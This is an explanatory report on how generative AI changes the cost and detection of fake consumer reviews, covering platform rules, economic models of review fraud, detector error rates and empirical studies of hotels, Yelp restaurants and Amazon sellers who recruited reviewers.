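# How generative AI changes the economics and detection of fake consumer reviews

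## What fake reviews are and how review systems work

An online consumer review is a public rating of a product, service or business by someone who claims to be a customer. The rating is usually from one to five stars, often with a few sentences of text. A fake review does not reflect a genuine experience of the product or service and is meant to mislead. Businesses have been writing and buying fake reviews for about as long as websites have collected reviews.

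In the early 2020s, language models made the text of fake reviews cheaper to produce. A language model is an AI system that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can write a plausible hotel review in seconds and then produce hundreds of variations. Posting them still requires accounts, sometimes purchases, and a way to get past the checks run by the platform (the site that publishes the reviews). These tools also make it easy to confuse whether a machine wrote a review with whether the review is false.

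### Why buyers rely on strangers

A shopper looking at a kettle online can't lift it or open the lid, and even in a shop she couldn't tell whether it will still work next year. The seller usually has a better idea. Economists call this gap information asymmetry. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report on the fake review trade for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes online reviews as helping to close it.

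Suppose a shopper is considering a £25 kettle that is worth £40 to her if it is sound and nothing if it is faulty. If p is the probability that it is sound, her expected gain from buying it is 40p − 25 pounds, which is positive only when p is above 0.625. If half of all such kettles are sound and she cannot tell which, she will not buy one, and honest sellers lose a sale that would have left both sides better off.

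If reviews give a high rating to 90 per cent of sound kettles and 20 per cent of faulty ones, the share of sound kettles among the highly rated is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and a shopper who buys one gains nearly £8 on average. If the makers of faulty kettles then buy enough fake reviews to get 60 per cent of their products a high rating, that share drops to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. A shopper who doesn't know about the fakes keeps buying highly rated kettles and loses £1 on average, while one who does know stops buying them, including the sound ones.

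Reviews also discourage sellers from shipping poor products. A seller who does so makes money at first but loses sales once the first buyers post reviews. This deterrent works only if later buyers can see what earlier buyers really got. A reputation signal is any public rating, review or badge from which a buyer infers quality.

### From single reviews to stars and rankings

A popular product can have thousands of reviews, more than anyone will read, so platforms condense them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its guidance for businesses, *Fake reviews* (2025), uses the term "consumer review information" for everything that derives from reviews, including overall ratings, review counts, rankings and summaries.

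The simplest way to calculate an overall rating is to average the individual scores. Under its *Content guidelines* (2026), Hotels.com converts each guest's score to a mark out of ten and averages the marks. A simple average moves easily when there are few reviews. If a product has twenty reviews averaging 3.5 stars and its seller adds ten fake five-star reviews, the average rises to 4.0. If it has two thousand reviews with the same average, those ten fakes raise it by less than a hundredth of a star. New and obscure listings therefore have the most to gain from fake reviews.

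Amazon calculates star ratings with models that give extra weight to recent reviews and to reviews from people who bought the item. An Amazon employee wrote in a seller forum thread, *Rating not changing after 5 star*, that a star rating from someone without a verified purchase does not count towards a product's stars until the person adds text, an image or a video. Text can therefore make a rating count even if no shopper reads it, and language models have made text cheap to produce.

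Reviews also affect which businesses a shopper sees. Google tells business owners that more reviews and positive ratings can improve their ranking in local search results, which also depends on distance and how well the business matches the search. Tripadvisor, the travel review site, ranks hotels on the quality, quantity and recency of their reviews, according to the Hospitality Net trade article *How your TripAdvisor ranking is calculated*, so a hotel with a slightly lower rating can rank above one with a higher rating. A business that wants a better ranking therefore has reason to want a steady supply of reviews as well as good ones.

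The text of reviews influences shoppers' choices in several ways. Shoppers on Amazon can sort for the reviews that others found most helpful, search reviews for a feature, or read a short AI summary of the most common themes. A false claim in a review can reach shoppers through the summary even if they never open the review. The CMA therefore expects platforms that remove a fake review to correct the ratings, counts, rankings and AI summaries that drew on it.

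### Who may post

Tripadvisor is an open site. Its *Content Integrity Policy* requires reviewers to certify that they are describing their own experience, but the company does not ask for third-party proof. The company reasons that when twelve people eat together and one pays, all twelve have an experience to review.

A verified review is one that the platform has tied to a recorded purchase, booking or other transaction. Booking.com's *Content guidelines*, for example, allow a review only from a customer who booked through the site. A guest who arrives but leaves early may still post a review, but someone who cancels before check-in does not receive an invitation to do so. Many sites publish both verified and unverified reviews. Amazon does this and lets readers filter for the verified ones.

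A "verified" review may come from someone who never used the product. *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, a policy paper from the British consumer group Which?, distinguishes checks on the user from checks on the transaction. An email address or identity document shows only that an account belongs to somebody. An old account with a real history will pass a check on the user but fail a check on the transaction if its owner never bought the product.

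Strict checks also exclude some honest reviewers. The consumer group Which? mentions customers who worry about privacy and those whose dealings with a business went so badly that they never completed a purchase. The CMA adds people who received the product as a gift. A transaction check also does little to stop buyers whom the seller has paid for praise, because they did buy the product.

### Kinds of manipulation

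Self-promotion is the simplest kind of fake review. Tripadvisor (2025) calls it "review boosting" and applies the term to positive reviews by owners, employees or anyone else affiliated with the business. Other fake reviews attack rivals, as when a restaurant owner poses as a disappointed diner at the place across the road. Hotels.com forbids its hotels to write such reviews or to ask travellers to write them. Harshness alone doesn't make a review an attack. The CMA states that a review reflecting the reviewer's experience is not fake just because the trader objects to it.

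A business that doesn't want to write fake reviews itself can hire a review broker, which recruits reviewers or sells reviews to businesses. In one method, listed among the CMA's examples, recruits buy the product with their own money, post a positive review and then collect a refund. Because the purchase is real, the platform may well mark the review as verified. Other brokers sell software-generated reviews that look like the work of individual consumers, or help clients set up accounts that escape detection. Osborne describes sellers paying in free products or commissions, with much of the recruiting done openly on Facebook. NBC DFW reported that Tripadvisor treats paid reviews as a separate category from boosting.

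Insider reviews are harder to classify. An employee may use and love her company's blender, but a reader would still want to know that she works there. In the United States, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, requires officers and managers who review their own company's products to disclose the connection clearly. The rule, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), also limits their soliciting of undisclosed reviews from staff and relatives. FTC staff warn that even openly labelled insider reviews can raise the average star rating, which may be all that a shopper looks at.

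An incentivised review is one given in return for money, a discount or a free product. It may be honest, and the reviewer may disclose the incentive or hide it. The CMA permits such reviews if readers can see that there was an incentive and the content reflects a genuine experience. FTC staff object to paying for a particular opinion, even by implication. Their example is a steakhouse that offers a $5 coupon to customers who tell it how much they "loved" their visit. Platforms can be stricter than the law. Hotels.com bars hotels from offering any incentive, though it sometimes gives guests coupons itself, whatever their opinion, and labels the resulting reviews.

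A business can suppress negative reviews by threatening critics, withholding low ratings from its own website, or asking for reviews only from customers who seemed happy. The average rating will then mislead even if every remaining review is true. True reviews can also mislead through what the CMA calls "catalogue abuse", where a seller attaches the reviews of one product to a materially different one.

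The definition of "fake" affects any count of fake reviews. Which? uses the word only for reviews by people with no first-hand experience, and calls biased praise from paid buyers "misleading". British law defines a fake review more broadly, as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". This includes a review by a real buyer who claims to be satisfied when she wasn't. The broader definition is better for judging reviews as a guide to quality, since both kinds of review mislead shoppers.

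### Authorship and honesty

All of these practices existed when people wrote every word themselves. A language model can now write the text instead, but who or what wrote a review doesn't determine whether it is true.

| | Genuine experience | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Human wrote the text** | A hotel guest types up her own stay, noisy lift included. | A restaurant owner poses as a diner and praises his own kitchen. |
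| **Language model wrote or worded the text** | A man who writes little English lists what is wrong with his vacuum cleaner, has a language model turn the list into a paragraph, checks it and posts it. | A broker generates fifty five-star reviews of a garage door firm and posts them from accounts whose supposed owners never hired it. |

A machine-written review is one written mainly by a language model. An AI-assisted review, like the one about the vacuum cleaner, describes a real experience with a language model's help on the wording. That help can range from correcting a verb to writing a whole first draft, so there is no sharp boundary between the table's two rows.

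A man who truthfully reviews his vacuum cleaner does not defraud anyone by getting help with the wording from a bilingual nephew or a language model. Readers trust that a reviewer used the product and that the events he describes happened, and help with the wording changes neither. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* (2024) mentions non-native English speakers who use AI tools to get the language of their reviews right.

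Language models tend to fill gaps with invented details. If a hotel guest asks one to write a friendly review, the draft may praise a breakfast she didn't eat. If she posts it unread, part of her review is untrue, even though she may not have meant to mislead anyone. An honest review therefore depends on the guest checking the draft against what happened.

Platforms have different rules on AI-written reviews. Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News that they would accept AI-assisted reviews of genuine experiences, while Yelp wants reviewers to write their own copy. Hotels.com requires a first-hand experience and says the review "must not be generated using AI". Tripadvisor also removes reviews that it identifies as AI-written, and says it does so partly to spare readers a "sea of sameness". That is a reasonable concern for a travel site, but it is about dull prose, and a guest can break a ban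 on AI writing while describing the hotel truthfully.

The same distinction split the FTC. In 2024 the agency brought a case against the company behind Rytr, an AI writing service with a tool for generating reviews. Two commissioners dissented, arguing that a consumer could use the tool "to draft an honest and accurate review", as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum*. The FTC later reopened the settled case and vacated its own order, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) called exceptionally rare. The agency now recognised legitimate uses, including producing an editable first draft of a review, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026).

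### Detectors and their errors

A text detector is software that judges from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text, so it can at best sort reviews into the rows of the table. A perfect text detector would flag the man with the vacuum cleaner and miss the restaurant owner. Behavioural detection looks for fake reviews by examining accounts, timing, devices and the links between reviewers and products, so it helps more directly to sort reviews into the columns. A third approach is the watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model's operator puts into generated text so that software with the right key can recognise it. Like a text detector, it concerns authorship.

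Whatever method a platform uses, some fakes get through. The fraction of posted fake reviews that it does not remove is their survival share.

Two measures describe how often a detector flags reviews it shouldn't. The false positive rate is the share of human-written reviews (or honest ones, if the software is looking for fakes) that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that it flagged correctly. Even with a low false positive rate, a detector can have low precision if few reviews are machine-written. For example, a detector might catch 90 per cent of machine-written reviews and have a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If 100 out of 1,000 reviews were machine-written, it would flag 90 of those and 45 human-written ones, for a precision of 67 per cent. If only 20 were machine-written, it would flag 18 of those and 49 human-written ones, and its precision would fall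 to 27 per cent.

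## Economic models of review fraud and what cheaper text changes

A seller has reason to buy fake reviews when they bring in more than they cost. Writing the reviews is one of those costs, and language models have lowered it. Economic models of review fraud were developed well before this happened, and they help explain how much the price of text matters and to whom.

### Why the weaker product gets more fakes

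In 1999 a marketing firm's staff posed as fans on Britney Spears message boards and recommended a new singer, Christina Aguilera. In *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, Mayzlin (2006) asked whether people who know this happens should still listen to praise from strangers.

Mayzlin's model has two firms selling rival products at the same price, one better than the other. The firms and some early customers know which is better, and those customers post a fixed number of truthful messages. A new shopper initially thinks each product is equally likely to be the better one. She reads one message, picked at random from all those posted, and buys. Each firm can add anonymous messages praising its own product. The shopper knows this but can't tell which messages are fake.

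Posting N fake messages costs a firm aN + N²/2. The first term is a flat cost of a per message. The second makes each additional message more expensive than the last, because posters run out of easy places to post. Each additional message also brings less benefit as praise accumulates. The better product already has free praise from real customers, so its maker gains less from adding fakes and buys fewer than the maker of the weaker product. But the rising cost stops the weaker product from catching up, so the better one still has more praise in total and following a recommendation still makes sense.

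In Mayzlin's model, cheaper text does modest harm as long as something else makes each fake harder to post than the last. If real customers post 10 messages, the flat cost a is 1, and a sale is worth 43.2 in the same units, the weaker product gets 2 fakes and the better one none, so 10 of the 12 messages, or 83 per cent, recommend the better product. If writing were the whole flat cost and became free, a would fall to zero. The weaker product would then get about 2.6 fakes and the better one about 0.6, and the share recommending the better product would drop only to 80 per cent. If every part of the cost fell to a tenth, including the part that rises with volume, the share would be 62 per cent, not far above chance.

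In the model, as the number of honest reviewers approaches zero, no equilibrium remains in which online praise is worth following. Mayzlin concluded that regulation matters most where genuine messages are few and a sale is valuable, and gave forums on cancer treatments as a possible example.

Mayzlin assumed that a campaign was labour-intensive because posters had to talk to people in the community's own style, which seemed to rule out automation. That assumption is now outdated because a language model can imitate that style.

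### When fakes can help buyers

In Mayzlin's model, the weaker seller does most of the faking. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, worked out more generally when the weaker seller fakes more and when the better one does. Suppose two sellers deserve 3 and 4 stars. If the better one buys more fakes, the site might show 3.2 and 4.6. The wider gap makes it easier for a shopper who understands the manipulation to tell the two apart despite the noise of individual opinions. If the worse one buys more, the site might show 3.8 and 4.2, which hides most of the difference.

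Which case applies depends on whether one more fake review, after its cost, is worth more to a good seller or a bad one. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) explain that for it to be worth more to the good seller, sales must rise faster and faster as the rating climbs. They find this plausible because ratings influence search results. Going from 4.4 to 4.6 stars might lift a product onto the first page, while going from 2.4 to 2.6 might do nothing for it.

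Dellarocas still found that in a broad class of settings where honest opinions are already precise, all firms and society would be better off if nobody could fake reviews. Firms are stuck in what Dellarocas called a "rat race". Shoppers mark down every rating because they expect some padding, so a firm that stops padding looks worse than it is. Dellarocas proposed filtering technology to make manipulation more expensive, whereas cheaper text makes it less expensive.

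Yasui's *Controlling Fake Reviews* (2023) models a single seller over time and assumes that faking reviews costs more as the seller's reputation and price rise. Sellers in this model buy more fakes when their reputation slips, and between two sellers with the same reputation, the one with the better product buys more. Rational buyers who know this can learn something from an inflated rating, while credulous buyers take it at face value and overestimate the product. Stricter filtering generally protects credulous buyers but can leave rational buyers with less information. Cheng's *Manipulation for Competition*, which models competing manufacturers, similarly finds that making manipulation more costly reduces it among makers of good products but may increase it among makers of poor ones.

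These results are a reason not to assume that every fake review hurts every buyer, but they are a weak argument for tolerating cheap fakes. They require shoppers to understand sellers' strategies and the better seller to pull ahead. Ratings stop at five stars, so if fakes cost almost nothing, both sellers could push their ratings towards the top and the gap would close.

### How fakes blend in

In the models so far, sellers choose how many fake reviews to buy. Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2021), in *Fake Reviews*, asked what a fake review should say if readers are wary of fakes.

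In their model a product is either good or bad. With probability q, a review comes from an honest customer. Her experience gives her an imperfect signal of quality, a number between 0 and 1, which she reports truthfully. High signals are more likely if the product is good. With probability 1 − q, the review comes from a faker who wants the reader to think well of the product and doesn't know its quality. The reader knows q but not who wrote the review.

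A faker who always gave a perfect score would give himself away, because honest scores vary. Instead, he picks at random from a range of high scores, choosing the highest ones most often. In equilibrium, he uses each score just often enough that all the scores in the range are equally persuasive. If one were more persuasive than the others, fakers would use it more often until it lost that advantage.

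In the paper's example, three-quarters of reviews are honest, and the fake ones are spread across all scores above two-thirds. A reader initially thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad. If there were no fake reviews, a score of 0.9 would make her 90 per cent sure that the product is good. With a quarter of reviews fake, a score of 0.9 makes her only 67 per cent sure, and so does a perfect 1. A score of 0.5 or 0.6 still makes her 50 or 60 per cent sure, because no fake reviews have those scores.

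The same formula gives the ceiling for other shares of fakes. If one review in ten is fake, a single glowing review can make the reader at most 76 per cent sure. If half are fake, the ceiling is 59 per cent, and if three-quarters are, it is 54. Faking costs nothing in this model and q is fixed, so the model can represent cheaper text only as a lower q. When q is lower, honest praise is much weaker evidence, and readers need more reviews to recognise a good new product. They still learn from each additional review, but more slowly.

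Readers have to know roughly how common fakes are for this to work. Survey experiments by Gandhi and colleagues offer some support for that assumption. Amazon shoppers had reasonable beliefs about how common fake reviews were overall but were poor at saying which products used them. Many individual shoppers may still be naive. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) adds readers who believe every review. As the share of wary readers grows, fakers spread their reviews over a wider range of scores to stay credible. This helps the remaining naive readers, because the fakes exaggerate less, but hurts those who were already wary, because the fakes overlap with more of the honest reviews.

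Glazer and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that a platform can't do better than to publish everything. Deleting extreme scores or lumping scores together makes readers worse off, because the fakers adapt and the honest reviews lose detail. But the platform in the model sees only the message, while a real one also sees accounts, payments and timing, which may differ between honest customers and a broker's recruits. The result is therefore evidence against filtering reviews by their content, but has little bearing on behavioural detection.

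### Detail as evidence of effort

Shoppers have also had reason to trust a long, specific review because somebody took the trouble to write it. The economist Michael Spence set out the general idea in 1973, which is that an action can reveal a person's hidden quality if it takes effort or money, and takes more for people who lack that quality.

Suppose a faker gains $2 from a kettle review that readers believe. A customer who has used the kettle for a month can easily describe its sticking lid, but the faker would need $3 worth of time to research and invent such details. He posts "Great product!" instead, so detail is a fairly good sign of a real customer. Once a language model supplies the details for free, he includes them too, and detail no longer distinguishes real customers from fakers.

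The best measurements of this loss come from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for work with a short written proposal. Before language models became widespread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became widespread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted job completion. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

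After a large online labour platform introduced an AI cover-letter tool, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 51 per cent, and employers turned to other evidence, including work histories (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025). Shoppers could similarly give more weight to a reviewer's history, a photograph or a purchase badge.

Shoppers may be slow to stop giving weight to detail in reviews. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a paper on how people judge others by their written messages, reports that readers still form overly positive impressions even though AI writing tools are widespread. A shopper with the same habit would keep favoring detailed reviews even when the detail takes no effort to produce.

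Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, modelled how people try to show their ability to an assessor when a writing tool helps the less able more. Able people can produce so much more that imitating them isn't worthwhile. If producing that much isn't worthwhile for them either, everyone may send the same thing and get the same assessment. Able people also turn to evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, and provide as much of it as the assessor can take.

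Reviews differ from job applications in two ways. An applicant gains from being believed, whereas an honest reviewer usually gains nothing and has little reason to write twice as much to outdo the fakers. Reviews are therefore more likely than applications to end up all looking alike. But a cover letter matters largely as proof of effort, while a review also contains facts. "The lid sticks after a month" is useful to a buyer if it's true, however little effort it took to write.

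### The cost of a fake review that lasts

A fake that the platform removes at once is worth little to the seller. What matters is the cost of one that stays up:

**Cost per lasting fake = (text + account + purchase + posting + expected penalty) ÷ survival share**

The division accounts for removed reviews, since a seller who loses half of his fakes has to post two to keep one. The expected penalty is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss, such as a legal fine or a suspended listing.

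In Yasui's model, a seller who arranges a fake purchase reimburses the reviewer for the price of the product but also receives that price as a sale, so he loses only the platform's fee. If the fee is 15 per cent and the product sells for $40, he pays out $40 and gets $34 back, a loss of $6. Yasui leaves out the cost of production. If making and shipping the product costs $9, the fake purchase costs the seller $15 in total.

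*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists the prices OpenAI charged for text in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o mini, a small model released in July 2024, cost $0.0006 per 1,000 output tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 33-word review takes about 44 tokens and costs $0.000026, and a dollar buys about 38,000 reviews. A 200-token prompt, at $0.00015 per 1,000 tokens, would roughly double the cost, but a dollar would still buy nearly 18,000 reviews.

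By late 2026 there are much stronger models, and some cost more per token, but generating a review is still cheaper than paying a person to write one at almost any token price. At $60 per million output tokens, a hundred times the July 2024 rate, the 44-token review would cost about a quarter of a cent. If the model also used 1,000 tokens of billed reasoning first, the total would be about six cents. A person paid $15 an hour who spends eight minutes on a review costs $2.

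The next table uses that $2. The other amounts are invented for illustration and are not prices observed from brokers.

| Illustrative cost of one fake | Marketplace that requires a purchase | Open site |
|---|---|---|
| Text | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Account | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| Purchase | $15.00 | none |
| Posting | $2.00 | $0.25 |
| Expected penalty | $3.00 | $0.25 |
| **Total per posted fake** | **$26.00** | **$3.00** |
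| Cost per lasting fake if half survive | $52 | $6 |
| The same with free text | $48 | $2 |

Free text saves the marketplace seller 8 per cent and the open-site seller 67 per cent. If the open site then improves its detection and cuts the survival share from 50 to 10 per cent, a lasting fake there costs $10, compared with $6 when people wrote the text. To get back to $6, the open site would have to cut the survival share to 17 per cent. The marketplace could get back to its original $52 by cutting the share from 50 to 46 per cent.

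A review's text can affect whether it survives, though the formula treats the two as separate. Some fakes used to get caught because a broker had pasted the same paragraph under fifty products, and a language model can make all fifty different. If that raised survival on the marketplace from 50 to 60 per cent, the cost per lasting fake would drop from $48 to $40, twice the saving from free text, so better text may matter more than cheaper text. Lerman and colleagues found that ratings on Trustpilot shifted mainly after releases of new models and not after price cuts, which is consistent with text already being so cheap that a further discount hardly mattered.

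A fixed cost per fake is another simplification. Mayzlin and Yasui both assume that this cost rises with volume, since a seller has to look harder to find a thousand reviewers than to find ten. A fake removed after two weeks may also have brought in enough profit during a product launch to cover its cost.

### What AI agents could make cheaper

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software, for example by opening a browser and filling in forms. Lerman and colleagues note that AI systems can increasingly browse the internet and act on platforms by themselves. These abilities could affect costs that cheaper text does not change.

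Posting is the obvious task to automate, because it consists of logging in, finding the listing and submitting a form. Accounts also need upkeep. An account that has only ever praised one garage door firm looks suspicious, so brokers have a reason to build up a plausible history of other reviews, and an AI agent could do that every week without wages. For brokers who work across borders, a model that writes in German as easily as in English removes the need to hire a German speaker, although this is a further saving on text.

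If agents eliminated the $2 for posting in the marketplace example and halved the $4 for the account, the cost of a posted fake with free text would fall from $24 to $20, and the cost of a lasting one from $48 to $40. On the open site, the same changes would cut the cost of a lasting fake from $2 to $1. Agents can't eliminate the price of the product, the platform's fee or the charge for a phone number that the site insists on verifying.

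Agents might also be easier to catch. If one program runs two hundred accounts, they may share devices, working hours and habits. If that cut the share of fakes that survive on the marketplace from 50 to 25 per cent, a lasting fake would cost $80 even with the cheaper posting. There is little direct evidence so far on which effect is larger. Lerman and colleagues found short bursts of reviews after new models appeared, but people pasting in generated text could also have produced them.

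### What a platform gains from removing fakes

The survival share depends on how hard the platform tries to remove fakes, and a platform that earns commission can both gain and lose from them. If fakes bring a seller 100 extra sales, 80 of them taken from rivals on the same site, the platform earns additional commission on the other 20. It also earns more on all 100 if the seller has raised the price. But some shoppers may come to distrust the site's ratings and buy less.

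Gandhi and colleagues tried to measure both effects on Amazon. They tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought reviews through private Facebook groups, estimated how shoppers respond to ratings, and simulated the market without fake reviews. They call the direct deception of shoppers "misinformation" and the general discounting of ratings "mistrust". Misinformation harmed shoppers by leading them to worse products. Mistrust on its own left shoppers slightly better off in the 2024 simulations, because sellers of good products could no longer rely on ratings to stand out and had to compete on price.

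In the 2024 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Amazon would have lost a little revenue by eliminating all fake reviews along with the misinformation and mistrust they cause. It would have lost more by removing them without shoppers knowing, because shoppers would have kept distrusting ratings that were now accurate. The 2025 version (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li) concludes instead that fake reviews "ultimately harm" the platform, but it still identifies important limits on platforms' incentives to police manipulation.

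The result changes sign between versions of the same study, so it is too fragile to show that Amazon profits from fakes. The simulations do support the idea that a platform can have much less interest in removing fakes than its customers have. Shoppers gain when fewer fakes mislead them, even if they never hear about the removals. The platform gains when shoppers trust its ratings more, and in the 2024 simulations Amazon profited most when trust rose without much reduction in misinformation. A platform therefore has more reason to publicise how many fakes it removes than to find out how many it has missed.

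## Studies of real marketplaces: how common fake reviews are and what they do to sales

Economic models can predict which sellers will buy fake reviews, but only data from real sites can show who does buy them and whether it pays. These data are hard to collect because a competent fake looks like an honest review. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) recall that a fault on Amazon's Canadian site in 2004 revealed who had written its book reviews, and some were evidently written by the books' own authors and publishers. Researchers can't count on such accidents, so they look for evidence of fakes outside the text, such as a difference between the reviews on two sites, a platform's own filter, or a seller caught recruiting reviewers.

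### Hotels on two sites

Mayzlin and colleagues compared reviews of the same hotels on Tripadvisor and on Expedia, a travel booking site. Anyone could post on Tripadvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so a faker had to pay for a room by credit card. Owners who fake reviews are therefore likely to post most of them on Tripadvisor.

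The study tested whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels with more reason to cheat, such as independents. A gap alone would not prove that hotels post fake reviews, because the sites may attract different travellers. A difference between independent hotels and chains would not prove it either, because one kind may be better. Suppose an independent hotel gets five stars in 35 per cent of its Tripadvisor reviews and 28 per cent of its Expedia reviews, while a chain hotel gets 30 and 28 per cent. The gap is 7 points for the independent and 2 for the chain, and the method attributes the extra 5 points to fake reviews.

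Mayzlin and colleagues expected the most cheating from independent hotels with small owners, since a large company has more reputation to lose if caught. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel in the sample had 120 Tripadvisor reviews, 37 with five stars and 30 with one or two. At a hotel with those numbers, the extra fakes would make up about a fifth of the five-star reviews and a fifth of the one- and two-star reviews.

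The method measures only the difference between chain and independent hotels, so it can't show how common fakes are overall. If chains posted ten fakes each and independents seventeen, the estimate would still be seven. The estimate is also reliable only if Tripadvisor and Expedia users don't differ in how much they like independent hotels. If Tripadvisor attracted more people who love small family-run hotels, those hotels would score better there without any cheating. That preference wouldn't easily explain why nearby hotels got extra bad reviews, though, so the evidence for negative fakes is stronger.

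### Restaurants and Yelp's filter

Yelp, an American site for reviews of local businesses, runs software that moves suspicious reviews to a separate page. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) found that the software had moved roughly 16 per cent of restaurant reviews there, and used those reviews as a proxy for fraud.

Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants and those with more close competitors. A news story from Boston University, where Zervas taught, adds that chains were the least likely to cheat and that some restaurants posted fake negative reviews of places competing for the same customers. The pattern among hotels was much the same, and because Yelp's filter is unrelated to Expedia's booking rule, each study makes the other more believable. The filter may still have created part of the pattern. If the software is more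 likely to filter reviews from people who rarely post, and independent restaurants have more such customers, those restaurants would look more fraudulent than they are.

The 16 per cent is also easy to misread, because it depends on the filter's errors as well as on the number of fakes:

**Filtered share = (fraction of fakes caught × share of fakes) + (false positive rate × share of honest reviews)**

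Outsiders don't know the error rates of Yelp's filter, so the table uses three invented pairs. With each pair, the filter would remove exactly 16 per cent of reviews.

| Fraction of fakes caught | False positive rate | Fakes among all submitted reviews | Fakes among reviews left on the main page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 29% | 17% |

The share of fake reviews on the main page could therefore be almost zero or one in six. Zervas told The Harvard Crimson that Yelp "may misclassify" reviews, filtering out real ones and leaving fakes on the main page. The study is better evidence on which restaurants attract suspicious reviews than on how many reviews are fake.

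### Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by watching sellers buy reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for reviewers. The assistants identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020, and the researchers then tracked the products' reviews, prices, advertising and sales ranks on Amazon.

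The groups were easy to find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On a typical day in 2020, about 23 groups were active, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per group. These figures count some people more than once because sellers and reviewers joined several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but they soon came back.

Sellers usually refunded the full price through PayPal once the buyer had posted a five-star review. Most also covered the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15 per cent of the products, they added a cash commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States with a history of past reviews, and encouraged them to write at length and add photos. They typically asked reviewers to wait ten days after buying before posting. To avoid Amazon's notice, they told reviewers which words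 to search for instead of sending a direct link to the product.

UC Davis' *Inside the Underground Market for Fake Amazon Reviews* describes the same deal from the buyer's side. Rajvardhan Oak, a PhD student, saw a Facebook ad offering a free robot vacuum cleaner for a five-star review. He didn't want to risk $300, so he waited and tried a $20 neck pillow instead. Oak went on to study the trade. *The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021) describes what it sells as "fake reviews written by real customers". The paper calls these reviews incentivised, but the refund depends on praise, and according to He and colleagues many reviewers never used or even opened the product.

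An August 2021 draft of the Amazon study adds sales tax, PayPal's fee and commissions to the production cost and platform fee that a seller bears on a fake purchase:

**Cost of one fake = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's fee) + any cash commission**

In the draft, sales tax is 6.56 per cent, PayPal's fee is 2.9 per cent, and Amazon's fee is 8 per cent in some categories and 15 per cent in most others. With the 8 per cent fee and no commission, a seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make spends $19.37 on each fake review. An ordinary sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.37, an ordinary sale earns $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. If the product costs $10 to make, the seller needs only 1.1.

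In general, let m be the gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs), c Amazon's fee and t the tax and PayPal fee together, all as fractions of the price. The break-even number of extra sales is (1 − m + t + c) / (m − c). The price itself cancels out. The lower the production cost relative to the price, the fewer extra sales the seller needs, which favours poor products sold at the price of good ones. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

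The recruit writes the review as part of the deal, so cheaper text would save the seller very little. Recruiting buyers to post negative reviews of a rival's product is expensive, because the attacker pays the product's full price and the rival keeps the revenue. He et al. therefore thought fake negative reviews were unlikely in this market, unlike in the markets for hotels and restaurants.

The products whose sellers bought reviews came from many categories, the largest being beauty and personal care at 13 per cent. Their median age was about five months, compared with 15 months for competing products, but sellers recruited reviewers for only 94 of the 1,500 in the first month on sale. The products had a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars, slightly above the 4.2 of their competitors. Earlier campaigns that the researchers hadn't seen may have raised that rating. Hardly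 any of the sellers were well-known brands. The researchers found trademark records for the sellers of about 70 per cent of the products, and 84 per cent of those sellers were based in China.

The data cover only sellers who recruited reviewers in groups that an outsider could join, so a famous brand that bought reviews through a discreet agency would not appear in them.

### Ratings and sales during and after a campaign

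Campaigns lasted a median of six days and an average of 23. After one began, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and started to fall back about two weeks later. In a regression that also used data on 2,714 competing products, the increase was 0.11 stars. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled from about six and stayed high for more than a month. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results.

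Average sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week, but the reviews may not have attracted other customers. Every recruit has to buy the product, and there were about as many extra reviews as extra sales, so the recruits' own purchases could account for the whole increase. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

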